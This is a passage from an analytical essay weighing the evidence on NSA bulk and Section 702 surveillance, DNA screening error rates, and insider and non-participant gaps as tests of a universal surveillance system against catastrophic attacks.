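The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes (2014) called the study fatally flawed in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*. He argued that the NSA mainly watches foreigners abroad, so cases against American citizens and residents are the wrong place to look for its successes. A good foreign operation may stop a plot without leading to an American trial. Of the 105 incidents in the data, 24 happened before 2006, when the bulk programme first came under Section 215. He also objected to counting only how cases began, since phone records could help find accomplices after a bombing.

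The first three objections are good reasons not to treat 1.8 or 4.4 per cent as a measure of the NSA's overall value. The last objection matters less here. After a black ball, it may be too late to look for accomplices, so success at finding someone nobody yet suspects is close to the right thing to measure. People who noticed something and reported it did better at this than bulk data. Bostrom's list of partial measures includes better systems for whistleblowers.

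New America also found that detection did not always lead to action. The agencies' main example of success with phone records was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. After the NSA linked him to a number in Somalia, the FBI waited two months before it began to investigate and tap his phone. American agencies also knew before the September 11 attacks that two of the hijackers were in the country. In the earlier inequality, *r* can be months even when *d* is close to zero.

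### Targeted surveillance and the cost of extra checks

Section 702 has a better record. Analysts select individual foreigners abroad who are likely to have relevant information, so they start from a group in which threats are much more common. In 2023 a majority of the oversight board found that the programme was highly valuable, including for counterterrorism, and made the country safer, according to Lawfare. The majority also found serious intrusions on privacy. The board was less impressed by searches for Americans within the data, and found that the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of the searches' unique value in criminal investigations, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute.

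The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is more favourable. The board's staff say that NSA information from the programme appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, and that searches for information about Americans had helped to avert several threats to human life and critical infrastructure. The 63 per cent figure shows that officials use the information, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevents. The staff put much of their evidence in a classified version, so outsiders cannot judge whether other methods would have worked.

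Its independence is also uncertain. The board should have five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, but it had one when the staff published the report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the report emphasizes the danger of searching too little, which is unusual for a watchdog that had historically focused on misuse.

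The staff's concern illustrates the drawback of requiring confirmation. The FBI's searches for Americans fell by 87 per cent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and each now goes through one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. The staff think the reforms have discouraged unnecessary searches. But officials told them that paperwork, weariness with audits and fear of punishment for mistakes had also reduced the number of searches. The staff worry that agents might miss threats by not searching, though nobody knows how many of the lost searches would have been useful.

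These programmes are an imperfect test of a universal system. The Panopticon would collect far more than phone records, which don't show what a person is holding. But the NSA was looking for networks whose members call each other, while a Type-1 attacker might work alone and call no one. Society can also survive some missed attacks by ordinary terrorists, so the agencies never had to be as reliable as they would need to be against a pandemic pathogen.

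Software can now interpret much more than a list of calls, and DNA screening shows what automated detection can do under good conditions. SecureDNA made no random false alarms in its test, but it denied 0.4 per cent of genes, four times the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example. Even a correct match does not show whether the customer is a terrorist or a vaccine researcher. Flagging 0.4 per cent of eight billion people would produce 32 million alarms.

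### Countries outside the system and attackers inside it

All these figures assume that the system covers everyone. If a country of 80 million people refused to join, and one in a million of them would attack, it would contain about 80 attackers, as many as the 99 per cent system would miss in the rest of the world. Attackers from elsewhere could move there too. Other states could close their borders and search cargo, which might keep out most bombs, but a pathogen could still get through.

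Surveillance could also fail in countries that joined. A government might issue the tags but fail to repair them, lose control of a province in a civil war, or exempt its soldiers and senior officials. Attackers could use any of these gaps to prepare an attack, and they would have a strong reason to look for one.

The people who run the system would be especially well placed to defeat it. One officer for every thousand people would mean eight million officers worldwide. If one person in a million is an attacker, about eight of those officers would be attackers, not counting anyone who took the job in order to carry out an attack. They would know what the software looks for and could dismiss an alarm about a friend. The authorities could screen applicants, but screening is also fallible.

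Trusted insiders have caused serious trouble before. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory who had helped with the investigation. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. Snowden took secret documents from an agency that specializes in surveillance. He wanted to inform the public, but someone with worse motives might have had the same access. Bostrom notes that the senior officials who led the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

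Besides the supervision Bostrom describes, requiring two officers to agree before dismissing an alarm would make it harder for one officer to protect an attacker. This requirement would not stop an engineer who could change what the software ignores in every country, or a government that wanted the weapon for itself.
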